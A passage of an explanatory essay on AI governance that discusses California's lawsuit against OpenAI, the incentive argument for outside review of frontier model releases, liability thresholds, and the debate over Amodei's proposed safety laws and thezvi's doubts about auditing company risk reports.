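OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had identified, according to The Vanguard USA. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot". None of these statements addresses whether the company broke its own policies. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records that would help to decide this.

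### Whether one company should decide alone

Jackson approves of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks the company should not have been the one to make it. A developer profits from having the best model on the market, and a cautious one can lose customers to rivals that release theirs anyway. OpenAI has also repeatedly failed to secure its internal models and was slow to disclose some incidents. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess a model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

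The argument about incentives applies even if no one at OpenAI is reckless. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, bearing only a tenth of the loss raised the threshold for stopping from about 9% to 50%. Even after an excellent internal review, executives would still apply a threshold that was too high from the public's point of view. Legal liability can partly correct this. If it made the company bear half of the loss, the threshold would fall to about 17% (10/60).

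Opponents of outside control argue that it would do more harm than good. CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic". Others fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Another objection is that developers know their models better than officials do. Business Standard reports that many governments depend on companies for information about what AI systems can do, but that independent testing and oversight could help correct this imbalance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for independent oversight of advanced models.

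In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. According to Mynavi News, his proposal would let the authorities block training and internal use as well as release, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had followed the rules. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This is a notable concession from the head of one of those companies, although an established developer may find strict rules easier to bear than a new competitor would.

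How much such a law achieved would depend on its details. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company could not game. He asks who would audit the reports and who would judge whether they were good enough. Unlike Credit Suisse's committee, an authority could say no, but if it received only the developer's own summary, it would be about as poorly informed as that committee was with its page or two on each client.
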